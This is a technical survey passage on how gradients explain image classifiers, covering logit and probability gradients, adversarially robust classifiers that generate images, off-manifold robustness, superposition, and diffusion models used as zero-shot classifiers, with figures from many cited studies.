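fᵢ(x) = log p(y=i|x) − average over all classes j of log p(y=j|x)

A network of this kind would express the two-class decision above with the logits a and −a. The gradient of the first logit is (1, 0), so its b component is zero. Two such networks with the same predictions have the same logit gradients.

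The implicit density then also depends only on the predictions. The log-sum-exp equals minus the average log-probability of the classes. It is 1.84 for class probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and 1.10 for three equal probabilities, so an image with the first set of predictions has about twice the density of an image with the second. The density in such a network is high when the network gives most classes very low probability, which may still be related to how typical the image is.

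The logit gradient still doesn't explain the decision well, because it compares one class with the average of all the others. In a network with 1,000 classes, most of the others are irrelevant. A map for "husky" would mainly show what distinguishes a husky from teapots and lorries, even if the only other likely class was malamute.

The result doesn't cover connections added by hand, like the one in VGG19, or training objectives that act on the raw logits, such as JEM's or score matching. It also depends on the training algorithm. Marcotte and colleagues examined a simplified version of Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, on two-layer linear networks and attention layers. They found no conserved quantities except in a trivial case with one number per layer.

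### Gradients of the loss

A natural remedy is to differentiate something that depends only on the predictions. The gradient of the loss for class i is

∇ₓ ℓᵢ(x) = −∇ₓ fᵢ(x) + Σⱼ pⱼ ∇ₓ fⱼ(x)

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. If we add g to every logit, the first term changes by −∇ₓg and the second by +∇ₓg, because the probabilities add up to 1. The two changes cancel exactly.

Srinivas and Fleuret show that loss gradients have a weakness too, because two networks with nearly identical losses can have very different gradients. Suppose the two losses differ by a small, rapid ripple, ε·sin(mx). The losses are never more than ε apart, but their gradients can differ by εm for every pixel. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the losses differ by at most 0.001 while the gradients differ by up to 10.

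The ripple is a milder problem than the shift. It is present in the network's output, so the gradient correctly measures the effect of an extremely small change, but not the effect of a change large enough to see. This problem is smaller in smoother networks, but smoothness doesn't rule out a shift, since g can be as smooth as 10b.

When the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, so small, arbitrary effects of training can dominate the gradient map.

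### Gradients of the probabilities

The gradient of a class's probability also cancels the shift. For a target class t it equals

∇ₓ p_t = p_t(1 − p_t) · [ ∇ₓ f_t − Σ αₛ ∇ₓ fₛ ]

where the sum runs over the other classes and αₛ is the share of class s in their combined probability. The bracket compares the target with its competitors, weighted by how likely each one is. In the two-class example with the shift, it is (3, 10) − (1, 10) = (2, 0), which is right.

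Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of “Why Not Other Classes?”*, tested the difference by repeating experiments from Wang and Wang (2022). For nine ImageNet networks, they changed photographs in small steps, altering each pixel by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steps along the logit gradient raised the logit, while steps along the bracketed expression raised the probability of the class and the network's accuracy.

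They also applied Grad-CAM to a bird species classifier, using photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. The logit heatmaps for the top two species looked much the same and differed mainly in intensity, while the probability heatmaps were nearly complementary. One would expect this if logit maps contain a large component shared by the classes, though two similar birds would share some features under any method.

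In another test, Eriksson and colleagues kept only the regions that favoured the second species according to a heatmap, and blurred the rest. Before blurring, the second species had an average of 28.8% of the top two species' combined probability. Its share rose to 46.1% with the logit heatmap and to 75.9% with the probability heatmap.

Eriksson and colleagues point out that these results are unsurprising, since the tests measure probability and one of the methods differentiates probability. The advantage also depends on a close competitor. On photographs where the second species had a probability below 10%, the top species averaged 98.5% at first. Keeping the regions rated as favourable to it left it with 98.1% for the logit heatmap and 97.9% for the probability heatmap, and the two kinds of heatmap looked alike. So for confident predictions, at least in this network, the shared component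 did little to distort which regions were rated as favourable.

### Which gradient to use

Mehrpanah and colleagues use the gradient of the log-probability because it fits the theory of training they rely on, but they describe logit gradients as more common in explanation research.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally recommend probability gradients, except for methods such as Grad-CAM, where these gradients can almost vanish. The factor p_t(1 − p_t) in the probability gradient is 0.25 when the class has a probability of 50%, but only 0.001 at 99.9%. However, Grad-CAM on logits is the method they fooled with the altered VGG19. Their third suggestion, the log-probability, cancels the shift, but its gradient also shrinks as the probability approaches 1, because it contains the factor 1 − p_t.

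The bracket in the formula for ∇ₓp_t avoids both problems. It is the gradient of the log-odds, log[p_t/(1 − p_t)], so it cancels any shift and has no factor that vanishes when the network is confident. It can still pick up ripples, and like any gradient it describes only the effect of small input changes. But for explaining why a network chose one class over the others, it is a better default than the gradient of the raw logit or of the probability.

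Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid using logit gradients for interpretation. Where that isn't possible, they recommend networks trained with score matching or gradient-norm regularisation. The gradients of these networks reflect the data distribution more reliably, but describing that distribution is different from explaining a decision.

Someone who wants a density from a classifier can train it so that the shift doesn't affect the result. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) adds an extra class of artificial noise to the training data. If the noise is uniformly distributed, the best possible classifier's logit for class y minus its logit for the noise class equals log p(x|y) plus a constant. A shift changes both logits equally, so their difference stays the same. As with a GAN's discriminator, the network then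 learns the density as part of learning to classify, and the loss penalizes errors in it.

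## Classifiers trained against adversarial examples

Score matching and gradient-norm regularisation make a classifier's gradient maps clearer by adding a gradient term to the training objective. Robust training has no such term, and researchers developed it only to defend against attacks. Yet a robust classifier's input gradients are interpretable, and following them can produce recognisable images, a property that Dual Adversarial Training exploits.

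### Gradients that people can read

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel for classifiers of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and a simplified ImageNet with a few broad classes such as "dog" and "bird". The gradients looked like noise for ordinary classifiers, but for classifiers trained against adversarial examples they followed edges and other visible parts of the object, even though the only processing was to rescale the values and clip the extremes. Researchers now call these perceptually aligned gradients.

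Tsipras and colleagues then attacked the classifiers with much larger changes than they had used in training, raising the limit on the overall size of the change from 1 to 40 for the simplified ImageNet. The adversarial examples for the ordinary classifier still looked like noisy copies of the original photographs, but those for the robust classifier often looked like members of another class. Blending an original photograph into its altered version gave a plausible transition between the two classes, much like those that GANs produce.

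A toy problem in the same work suggests why the two kinds of classifier differ. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature matches it 95% of the time. Another 10,000 weak features each have variance 1 and a mean of only 0.04 times the label. Any one of them is nearly useless, but their average predicts the label with more than 99% accuracy, so ordinary training relies on them. An attack that can move every feature by 0.08 can shift the weak features' means to −0.04 times the label, so their average predicts the wrong label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy on this problem has at most 19% accuracy under such an attack. Robust training produces a classifier that uses the strong feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

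In photographs, the weak features would be faint pixel patterns that people don't notice. If robust training makes a classifier stop using them, its gradient has to concentrate on larger, visible features. The gradient map then looks better because the classifier decides differently, so it is poor evidence about how an ordinary classifier decides.

### Making pictures with a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used a standard network architecture, ResNet-50, with robust training and no generator. To make a picture of a chosen class, they proceeded as follows:

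1. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the training photographs of that class and draw a random image from it, which is usually a coloured blur.
2. Change the pixels by a small step along the gradient that lowers the loss for the class.
3. If the total change exceeds a fixed limit, scale it back to the limit. Repeat from the second step, 60 times in all.

For ImageNet the limit was 40, compared with 3 for the attacks during training. The variety comes from the random starting image, since the rest of the procedure is deterministic.

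Small changes to the objective turn the same procedure into an image editor. To fill in a missing square of a photograph, Santurkar and colleagues minimized

loss(x′, y) + λ · (size of the changes outside the square)

where x′ is the edited image, y is the label and λ sets how strongly to protect the rest of the picture. The results often resembled the missing content. Some failures were plausible but different from the original, and others were plainly wrong. The researchers also turned sketches into realistic images and horses into zebras.

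One failed edit helped reveal how a classifier told horses from zebras. The classifier had been trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel separately. Raising the "horse" score of a zebra photograph didn't produce a convincing horse, apparently because the classifier associated horses with blue sky. A gradient map might have hinted at this shortcut, but the edit made it easy to notice.

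The robust classifier's ImageNet pictures had an Inception Score of 259.0, higher than BigGAN's 233.1. Inception Score is high when a separate classifier labels each picture confidently and the labels vary across the collection. This favours pictures made by lowering another classifier's loss. Santurkar and colleagues call their samples "essentially adversarial examples", and adversarial examples for one network often affect others, so the separate classifier may be confident because of patterns that don't make the pictures more realistic. The robust classifier did much worse than BigGAN on FID, with 36.0 against 7.4 (lower is better). Its Inception Score on CIFAR-10 was also worse, at 7.5 against 9.22.

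The ImageNet classifier labelled only 45% of photographs correctly, so a network can generate recognisable objects from 1,000 classes without being especially good at classifying them. Later researchers used a robust classifier's gradients in dedicated generators. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses them to steer a diffusion model towards a class, because an ordinary classifier's gradients produce imperceptible, meaningless changes.

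### Rebuilding an image from its representation

Robust training also changes what the network's internal activity encodes. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took two unrelated photographs and changed the pixels of one until its representation, the activations just before the final layer, matched the other's as closely as possible.

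With an ordinary network, the altered photograph looked almost unchanged, even though its representation was nearly identical to that of a completely different target picture. With a robust network, the photograph came to resemble the target, not exactly, but closely enough that the main content was recognisable whatever photograph the search started from. When Engstrom and colleagues limited how much the pixels could change, they could still easily match the target's representation in the ordinary network. They could not do so in the robust network until the limit was much larger than the one used for attacks in training. The robust network's representation therefore resists change well beyond the small range of pixel changes that training covers.

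The reconstruction also worked for photographs of things outside the network's classes and for structured random patterns. Telling nine broad classes apart doesn't obviously require a code detailed enough to reconstruct what an unfamiliar object looks like. The robust network has learned more about images than its labels required, as one would expect from a generative model, though it may not use the extra information in its decisions.

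Adversarial training also helps with feature visualisation. Visualising an ordinary network usually involves adding a preference for natural-looking images, which makes it hard to tell how much of the picture comes from the network. Engstrom and colleagues maximised single units of a robust representation without this preference. They got recognisable patterns, such as stripes, that stayed the same across different starting images. The same patterns appeared in the real photographs that activated those units most.

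### Robust training as a way of shaping energy

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, explain the pictures by reading the logits as JEM does. Write E(x,y) for JEM's energy of an image with a label, and E(x) for its energy of the image alone. The usual classification loss is then

loss = E(x,y) − E(x)

An attack raises the classifier's loss. Zhu and colleagues found that during robust training on CIFAR-10, attacks raised E(x,y) and the parameter update then lowered it again. Repeating this over many images and attacks leaves the energy low and fairly flat around real photographs. JEM produces a similar result by raising the energy of its own samples instead. In an ordinary classifier, the energy changes sharply near a photograph, and changing the image to lower the energy tends to make it less realistic.

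If this is right, an attack shouldn't be essential, because random noise also sometimes raises the energy, though less efficiently. Zhu and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on photographs with added noise. Classifiers trained at the strongest of three noise levels generated recognisable cars, birds and ships. Those trained at the weakest had almost the same accuracy, but the shapes they generated were hard to make out.

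Parameter updates sometimes raised E(x) and sometimes lowered it, with no clear trend. Zhu and colleagues therefore generated pictures by following E(x,y) alone instead of the loss, and the pictures improved.

This explanation is incomplete, because the robust loss alone doesn't require E(x,y) to be flat. Adding the same amount to all of an image's logits changes E(x,y) but not the loss. Something else in training must keep the average logit steady, possibly gradient descent's tendency to keep the last layer's weights balanced across classes. In a network whose logits average zero, predictions that barely change under attack imply logits that barely change.

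Robust training is also a weak way to learn a density. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues measured a score-matching objective (lower is better) of 6.97 for an ordinary classifier, 2.83 for a robust one and 0.33 for JEM. The robust classifier's images had an FID of 60.90, compared with 38.40 for JEM. Zhu and colleagues' own method, JEAT, uses attacks that raise E(x,y) directly and adds a density term to the objective. It reduced the score-matching value to 0.023, but its FID of 38.24 was almost the same as JEM's.

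### Off-manifold robustness

The other main explanation, which Srinivas also helped develop, does not require the logits to encode a density. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) start from the common assumption that real images lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Moving along this surface turns one realistic image into another, for instance by rotating a dog's head, while moving off it adds things like static.

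They call a model off-manifold robust if noise pointing off the surface changes its output much less than noise in all directions does:

(average squared change from off-manifold noise) / (average squared change from all noise) ≤ ρ

A smaller ρ means more robustness of this kind. The paper measures the gradient's alignment in a similar way, as the share of its squared length that points off the surface. Its theorem states that the two quantities are equal for very small Gaussian noise, so a model ignores such off-manifold noise exactly to the extent that its gradient lies along the surface.

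Suppose a model's output changes by 3 for each unit of movement along the surface and by 1 for each unit off it. If the noise has variance σ² in both directions, the average squared change in output is 10σ², of which σ² comes from movement off the surface, so the ratio is 0.1. The gradient (3, 1) gives the same ratio, because its squared length is 10 and its off-surface component contributes 1. The theorem doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so it applies to both ordinary and robust classifiers.

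### Why an ideal gradient leaves out the background

A gradient can lie along the surface of real images and still highlight features unrelated to the label, because changing a meadow into a beach also turns one realistic photograph into another. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of it. If dogs and cats appear in front of the same backgrounds equally often, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

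The best possible classifier has gradients only in the signal. To see why, suppose that the object and the background are independent of each other within each class. Then

log p(x|y) = log p(object|y) + log p

The background term is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. Changing the background changes how typical the photograph is but not the probability of "dog". The gradient of that probability is therefore zero over the background, even when the background is rich and structured.

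This corrects the implicit-density account. Srinivas and Fleuret attributed readable gradients to a model of whole images, whose score includes the background. In an ideal classifier, a readable gradient of the prediction follows only the part of the data that bears on the label. The original account may still apply to the gradient of a single logit, which can contain the background's score. But Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss, which doesn't depend on any term that all the logits share. Their maps therefore describe the choice between labels, and explaining them doesn't require a good model of whole photographs.

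Robust training penalizes sensitivity in every direction, yet it has more effect off the surface than along it. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifier needs sensitivity along the surface to tell real images apart, but doesn't need it off the surface. They support this with an argument about simple linear models, and acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for deep networks.

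### Three regimes of robustness

To test the idea, Srinivas and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including attacks, added noise and a penalty on the gradient's length, and varied the strength of each. They estimated the surface of real images with an autoencoder and added noise along it or away from it. All the methods went through the same three regimes:

| Regime | Effect of off-manifold noise | Effect of on-manifold noise | Accuracy | Gradients |
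|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Large | Large | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Small | Still large | High | Most readable |
| Excessive robustness | Small | Small | Falls steeply | Less readable |

"Bayes-aligned" means aligned with the best possible classifier, which applies Bayes' rule to the true distributions. More robustness is not always better for interpretation, because past a certain point the network stops responding to differences that matter for the label.

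To measure readability without asking people, they compared each network's gradients with the score from a diffusion model, using a standard measure of visual similarity based on a neural network's activations. Similarity rose with robustness, peaked in the middle regime and then declined. They found the same rise on ImageNet, and the decline on a small-image version of ImageNet, for which they also trained excessively robust networks.

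Srinivas and colleagues used the diffusion model's score for the comparison because nobody has the gradients of the best possible classifier. But the score describes whole images of a class, including their backgrounds, while the theory predicts gradients that leave out the distractor. A close match is therefore equally consistent with the implicit-density account and their own.

In a smaller experiment that bears more directly on that choice, the researchers added the letter "A" to pictures of handwritten digits as a distractor, then put noise on either the digit or the letter. The ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in the robust network. With a large, varied set of classes, there may be no part of the picture that is purely a distractor, because backgrounds often give information about the label. A perfectly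 faithful gradient would then highlight most of the picture and be of little help to anyone interpreting it.

### Disagreements with people about categories

Readable gradients do not establish that robust classifiers see categories as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether they do, using images designed to make two robust classifiers disagree. They took four highly robust ImageNet classifiers and eight categories, such as lion, golden retriever and race car. For each pair of classifiers and each pair of categories, an evolutionary search adjusted the inputs of a BigGAN generator until the two classifiers confidently chose different categories from the pair. Because the generator had learned from photographs, the images contained object-like shapes instead of static.

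This produced 1,008 images. Ten of the sixty participants judged each image by choosing between the two categories. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine who judged the same image 85.0 to 86.8% of the time. The four classifiers, each tested on the images designed around it, matched people's answers only 48.6 to 51.3% of the time. They did no better on images that all ten people put in the same category.

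The two classifiers behind an image always give opposite answers, so every human answer agrees with exactly one of them. Those four percentages therefore have to average 50%, which makes them less striking than they look. One classifier could still have matched people well at the expense of the others, but none did.

Seventeen other robust classifiers provide a fairer test because they were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images were selected to make robust classifiers disagree, so the gap could be smaller on everyday photographs. Among the 17, Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust classifiers agreed with people more often.

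This is compatible with readable gradients. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to one image, and robust training constrains the network only within a small distance of real photographs. Neither determines where the boundary between "lion" and "golden retriever" should run through the unusual images in between.

### How much of image space counts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked even further from real photographs. For each class, they considered the region of all possible images to which a network gives a probability above 90%. They sampled this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed the threshold. Then they estimated its number of dimensions with the participation ratio:

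(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their main directions. Four directions with equal variance give 4. If one direction has a variance of 7 and the other three have 1 each, the result is 100/52, or about 1.9, because most of the variation lies along a single direction.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a set of points spans, was about 10 for real photographs of one class and about 3,060 for an ordinary network's region for a class. Nearly all of that region looks like noise to people. Its high dimensionality also helps explain adversarial examples, because a region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small change is enough to move the image into it.

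Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower-dimensional regions. The most robust still averaged about 250 dimensions, 25 times the figure for photographs. Samples became recognisable only in the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues could recognise deer, dogs and horses, whose regions had between 80 and 140 dimensions, in a network with 71% accuracy under attack, but they recognised nothing in another with 43%.

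The starting point matters when comparing this with the pictures that Santurkar and colleagues made. Their search began from an image with the typical colours and layout of the class, so it had a good chance of ending near real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues began from pure noise, and the same kind of network then usually classified an image as a member of the class while it still looked like noise. A robust classifier can learn enough about what makes a picture more doglike to improve a rough picture of a dog, without learning to reject everything that isn't a dog. It therefore has no reliable model of p(x).

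For an ordinary network, the dimension estimate partly measures how short the search was. The network reaches 90% confidence after a tiny change, so its samples stay almost as spread out as the noise they started from. Robust networks tend to be less confident, typically giving 60 to 70% to real photographs that they classify correctly, so the region above 90% may exclude many of those photographs.

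### Superposition

The explanations so far concern inputs and outputs. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in the network's internal features. A layer with 20 units can represent only 20 features if their directions must be at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can represent many more by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because activating one feature slightly activates every other feature whose direction overlaps with it.

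The interference is small on ordinary inputs, and the network can learn to ignore it, but an attacker can make it add up. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a "cat" feature by 0.1. Activating one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to "cat", but activating all 100 by that amount adds 0.5. Many small shifts also combined into a large one in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues. The weak features in that problem predicted the label, though, while the features an attacker activates here may have nothing to do with cats.

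Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks used more superposition and generally became easier to attack. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about half as large in a robust network as in an ordinary one. The arrangement of the features also matters, since networks became temporarily harder to attack when pairs of features shared a direction with opposite signs.

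The experiments on a real network used versions of ResNet18 trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. Nobody can count the true features of such a network, so the experiments used sparse autoencoders trained on its activations. When limited to the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, as one would expect if those networks packed fewer features into the same space. Attacks also activated more features. In the network's last stage, an ordinary photograph activated 126 features on average, and one altered by a multi-step attack activated 351. A weaker one-step attack raised the number only to 128.

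If robust training reduces superposition, single units would have less interference from unrelated features, which could explain why Engstrom and colleagues found recognisable patterns when they maximized the units' activations. It would also mean that sparse autoencoders work best on networks whose units are already the easiest to interpret. But the evidence from ResNet18 is indirect, because robust networks might discard detail and so have simpler activations that any autoencoder could reconstruct more easily. Gorton and Lewis can't directly change superposition in a network of this size, so they can't test whether reducing it would make the network robust.

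## Image generators used as classifiers

Robust classifiers can produce recognisable pictures even though they were trained only to predict labels. Conversely, diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, can classify photographs without further training, because they can measure how well a label accounts for an image. Used this way, a diffusion model is a generative classifier like naive Bayes, but with a far better model of p(x|y).

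### Generating by removing noise

Training a diffusion model starts by mixing a photograph x with random noise:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise with one value per pixel, and t is the noise level, typically from 1 to 1,000. As t rises, aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the photograph gradually disappears. The network receives the noisy image, the noise level and a label or caption c, and learns to predict ε. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, and repeats this until a clean picture remains.

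The best possible prediction equals the score of the noisy images multiplied by −√(1 − aₜ). Diffusion models therefore learn scores by design, unlike ordinary classifiers.

### Classifying by predicting noise

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, and Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, turned this training task into a classifier at about the same time. The method goes as follows:

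1. Choose a noise level and some random noise, and add the noise to the image.
2. Have the network predict the noise once for each candidate label, using a caption such as "a photo of a dog".
3. Record the squared error of each prediction.
4. Repeat with new noise, then choose the label with the smallest average error.

In a formula, the chosen label is

argmin over c of E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, c)‖² ]

where ε_θ is the network's prediction and the average runs over noise levels and noise. The justification is a lower bound on the log-probability of the image:

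log p(x|c) ≥ −E[ Σₜ wₜ ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, c)‖² ] + C

The weights wₜ depend on the noise level, and C is the same for every label if we ignore a small term. A smaller error therefore means a higher bound, so the method assumes that the label with the smallest error has the highest p(x|c). That assumption can be wrong, because the bound may be tighter for one label than for another.

Li and colleagues also weight all noise levels equally. On ImageNet, one of their models classified 79.1% of photographs correctly this way but only 74.0% with the exact bound, so the rule closest to the likelihood does not classify best. Clark and Jaini instead favour low noise levels, using weights of exp(−7t) for t from 0 to 1.

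Suppose a program tests a photograph of a dog with three samples of noise and gets these errors:

| Noise sample | Error for "dog" | Error for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 43 |
| 2 | 95 | 99 |
| 3 | 62 | 64 |
| Average | 65.7 | 68.7 |

"Dog" wins because its average error is lower by 3. The errors vary far more between noise samples than between labels, so the program has to use the same noise for every label. If it tested "dog" only with sample 2 and "cat" only with sample 1, "cat" would win by 52. Applying softmax to the negative average errors gives "dog" a probability of 95%. If all the errors were ten times as large, the label would stay the same but the probability would be almost 100%. The label is more reliable than the percentage because, without the bound's weights, nothing determines the right scale for the errors.

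The method's main weakness is the amount of computation it needs. A discriminative network scores every label in one run, while a diffusion classifier needs many runs per label. In Clark and Jaini's tests on CIFAR-100, sharing the noise between labels cut the number of runs by a factor of about 100, and dropping unlikely labels early cut it by another factor of 8 to 10. To identify the breed in a pet photograph, Li and colleagues tested every breed 25 times, then tested only the best five another 225 times, which took 18 seconds per photograph. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, one photograph took about 1,000 seconds.

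### How accurate they are

Li and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates images from captions, as a zero-shot classifier, meaning one not trained on the labels in the test. It classified 61.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A small version of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, reached 58.2%, and OpenCLIP, a larger open reproduction, reached 76.8%. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet with its labels reached 79.1%. ResNet-101, a standard discriminative network, reached 77.7%, and the best discriminative model in the comparison reached 81.2%.

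Clark and Jaini measured 61.9% accuracy on ImageNet for Stable Diffusion and 62.7% for Imagen, Google's image generator. CLIP scored 63.4% on photographs shrunk to Imagen's 64×64 pixels and 75.1% at its normal resolution. The generators tended to classify well the things they draw well. Imagen, which is good at drawing text, recognised 62.7% of house numbers, while Stable Diffusion, which draws text badly, recognised 13.4%.

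The generators did better than CLIP at matching properties to objects. Clark and Jaini gave each model a picture of two objects and had it choose between a description such as "a yellow sphere and a gray cube" and the same description with the colours swapped. Imagen chose correctly every time, Stable Diffusion 85% of the time, and CLIP 54% of the time, about what guessing would give. Imagen's advantage shrank or vanished on most other pairs of properties, and its separate language network may account for part of that advantage.

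Later work mainly tried to reduce the computation needed. *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Zero-Shot Generative Classification* (2024) reports 71.44% accuracy on ImageNet at 0.03 seconds per photograph. Its method combines a diffusion model with DINOv2, a separate network that produces representations of images, so the result isn't due to the diffusion model alone.

*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* replaces diffusion with a visual autoregressive (VAR) model. The model represents an image as 680 tokens from a fixed codebook, arranged in grids from coarse to fine, and predicts each grid from the coarser ones and the label. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives p(x|y) in one run per label, without the likelihood bound or noise samples used with diffusion.

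The plain version got 83.30% right on 100 ImageNet classes. But an invisible change to an image could replace 69% of its tokens and shift the likelihood. Averaging over ten slightly altered copies raised accuracy to 88.26%. Without averaging, the model reached 88.68% after it was fine-tuned to raise an image's probability under the correct label and lower it under a wrong one. This fine-tuning adds a discriminative signal, so the improved classifier is no longer purely generative. The final version also used the six coarsest grids to discard all but ten labels.

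| Classifier | Photographs | Sketches | ImageNet-A | Billions of operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (discriminative) | 91.90% | 45.5% | 2.0% | 4.1 |
| ViT-B/16 (discriminative) | 94.20% | 52.0% | 21.7% | 16.9 |
| Diffusion | 90.30% | 53.7% | 16.2% | 415,056 |
| Improved VAR | 89.32% | 34.0% | 10.0% | 4,649 |

The VAR classifier needs 89 times less computation than the diffusion classifier, but still over 1,000 times more than ResNet-50. Discriminative networks like ResNet-50 still perform better on ordinary photographs, with far less computation.

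A better generator can be a worse classifier. As the plain VAR model grew, its FID improved from 12.00 to 5.26 while its accuracy fell from 83.30% to 64.96%. According to the researchers, this happens because a larger model predicts the fine tokens so well from the coarse ones that even a wrong label barely worsens its predictions. The largest model increasingly confused similar classes, such as cocks and hens.

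### Shape, texture and agreement with people

People recognise a cat-shaped object with elephant skin as a cat, while most discriminative networks classify it by its skin. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, used 1,200 images with conflicting shapes and textures to measure shape bias, the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. They also used 16 other sets of sketches and distorted images, with 85,120 answers from 90 people who had seen each image for a fifth of a second.

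To find out whether models and people fail on the same images, they measured error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A person and a model agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images. If they agree on 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

All three generators tested had a shape bias above 90%, close to the human average of 96%. Imagen also had the highest error consistency with humans of any model in the comparison. These results looked like evidence that human vision might also rely on a generative model.

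Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) propose a more mundane cause in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. Imagen classified images of only 64×64 pixels, and shrinking an image removes fine texture. They shrank or blurred the test images for OpenCLIP, a discriminative model, without retraining it.

| Classifier | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
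|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 0.43 | 72% |
| Imagen (64×64 pixels) | 99% | 0.31 | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion (512×512) | 93% | 0.26 | 69% |
| Parti (256×256) | 92% | 0.23 | 58% |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 0.28 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64×64 | 91% | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 96% | 0.37 | 72% |

Blurring images made OpenCLIP's errors more like people's errors than Imagen's were. Wolff and colleagues suggest this is because the eye and the early stages of vision also filter out fine detail when a picture appears only briefly. A filter built from measurements of human contrast sensitivity reached an error consistency of 0.365, about the same as the best blur.

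This removes most of the support that error consistency gave to the generative explanation. Only Imagen had stood out on that measure, and the other two generators scored below unfiltered OpenCLIP. The result for shape bias is less complete. Stable Diffusion and Parti worked at much higher resolutions and still relied strongly on shape. They also did better than Imagen on images that contain only fine detail, so they can detect at least some of it. Wolff and colleagues did not test any generator at several resolutions. Imagen would be a poor subject for that test, because Clark and Jaini found that its high-resolution stages rely on the small image and respond little to the caption.

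Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise in diffusion training caused the generators' strong shape bias. Adding such noise to a ResNet-50's images during both training and testing raised its shape bias from 21% to 78%. But its accuracy fell from 56% to 43% and its error consistency from 0.21 to 0.18, so a stronger shape bias need not make a model more human in other ways. Diffusion noise also can't explain Parti's shape bias, because Parti predicts tokens in sequence and isn't a diffusion model. The measured bias also depends on the wording of the captions. CLIP's was 80% with the single caption used for the generators and 57% with the usual set of 80 captions. A shape bias above 90% remains unusual, but nobody has yet isolated its cause.

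The evidence on illusions is more anecdotal. Jaini and colleagues had generators reconstruct the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. The reconstruction faced left with the caption "duck" and right with "rabbit", which matches how people see each animal. The generators also placed a face correctly in a photograph of a rock. With only four images and no score, it is hard to tell whether these results reflect an understanding of the illusions or a skill at fitting a requested object to existing outlines.

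### Tests with misleading cues

The generators and discriminative models in these comparisons differ in data, size and architecture. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* controls for more of these differences by training both kinds of classifier from scratch on the same five datasets. The generative classifiers are diffusion models for images and an autoregressive model for text. In each dataset, a cue predicts the label in training but becomes unreliable in the shifted test. That test uses data from a new hospital for Camelyon, and the group with the lowest accuracy for the other datasets, such as blond men in CelebA.

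| Task | Misleading cue | Familiar data: discriminative / generative | Shifted data: discriminative / generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: land bird or water bird | Background | 88.8% / 96.8% | 32.2% / 79.4% |
| CelebA: blond or not | Gender | 92.4% / 91.2% | 50.5% / 69.4% |
| Camelyon: tumour in a tissue sample | Hospital | 95.2% / 98.3% | 78.3% / 90.8% |
| FMoW: land use in satellite images | Region and year | 51.1% / 62.8% | 27.5% / 35.8% |
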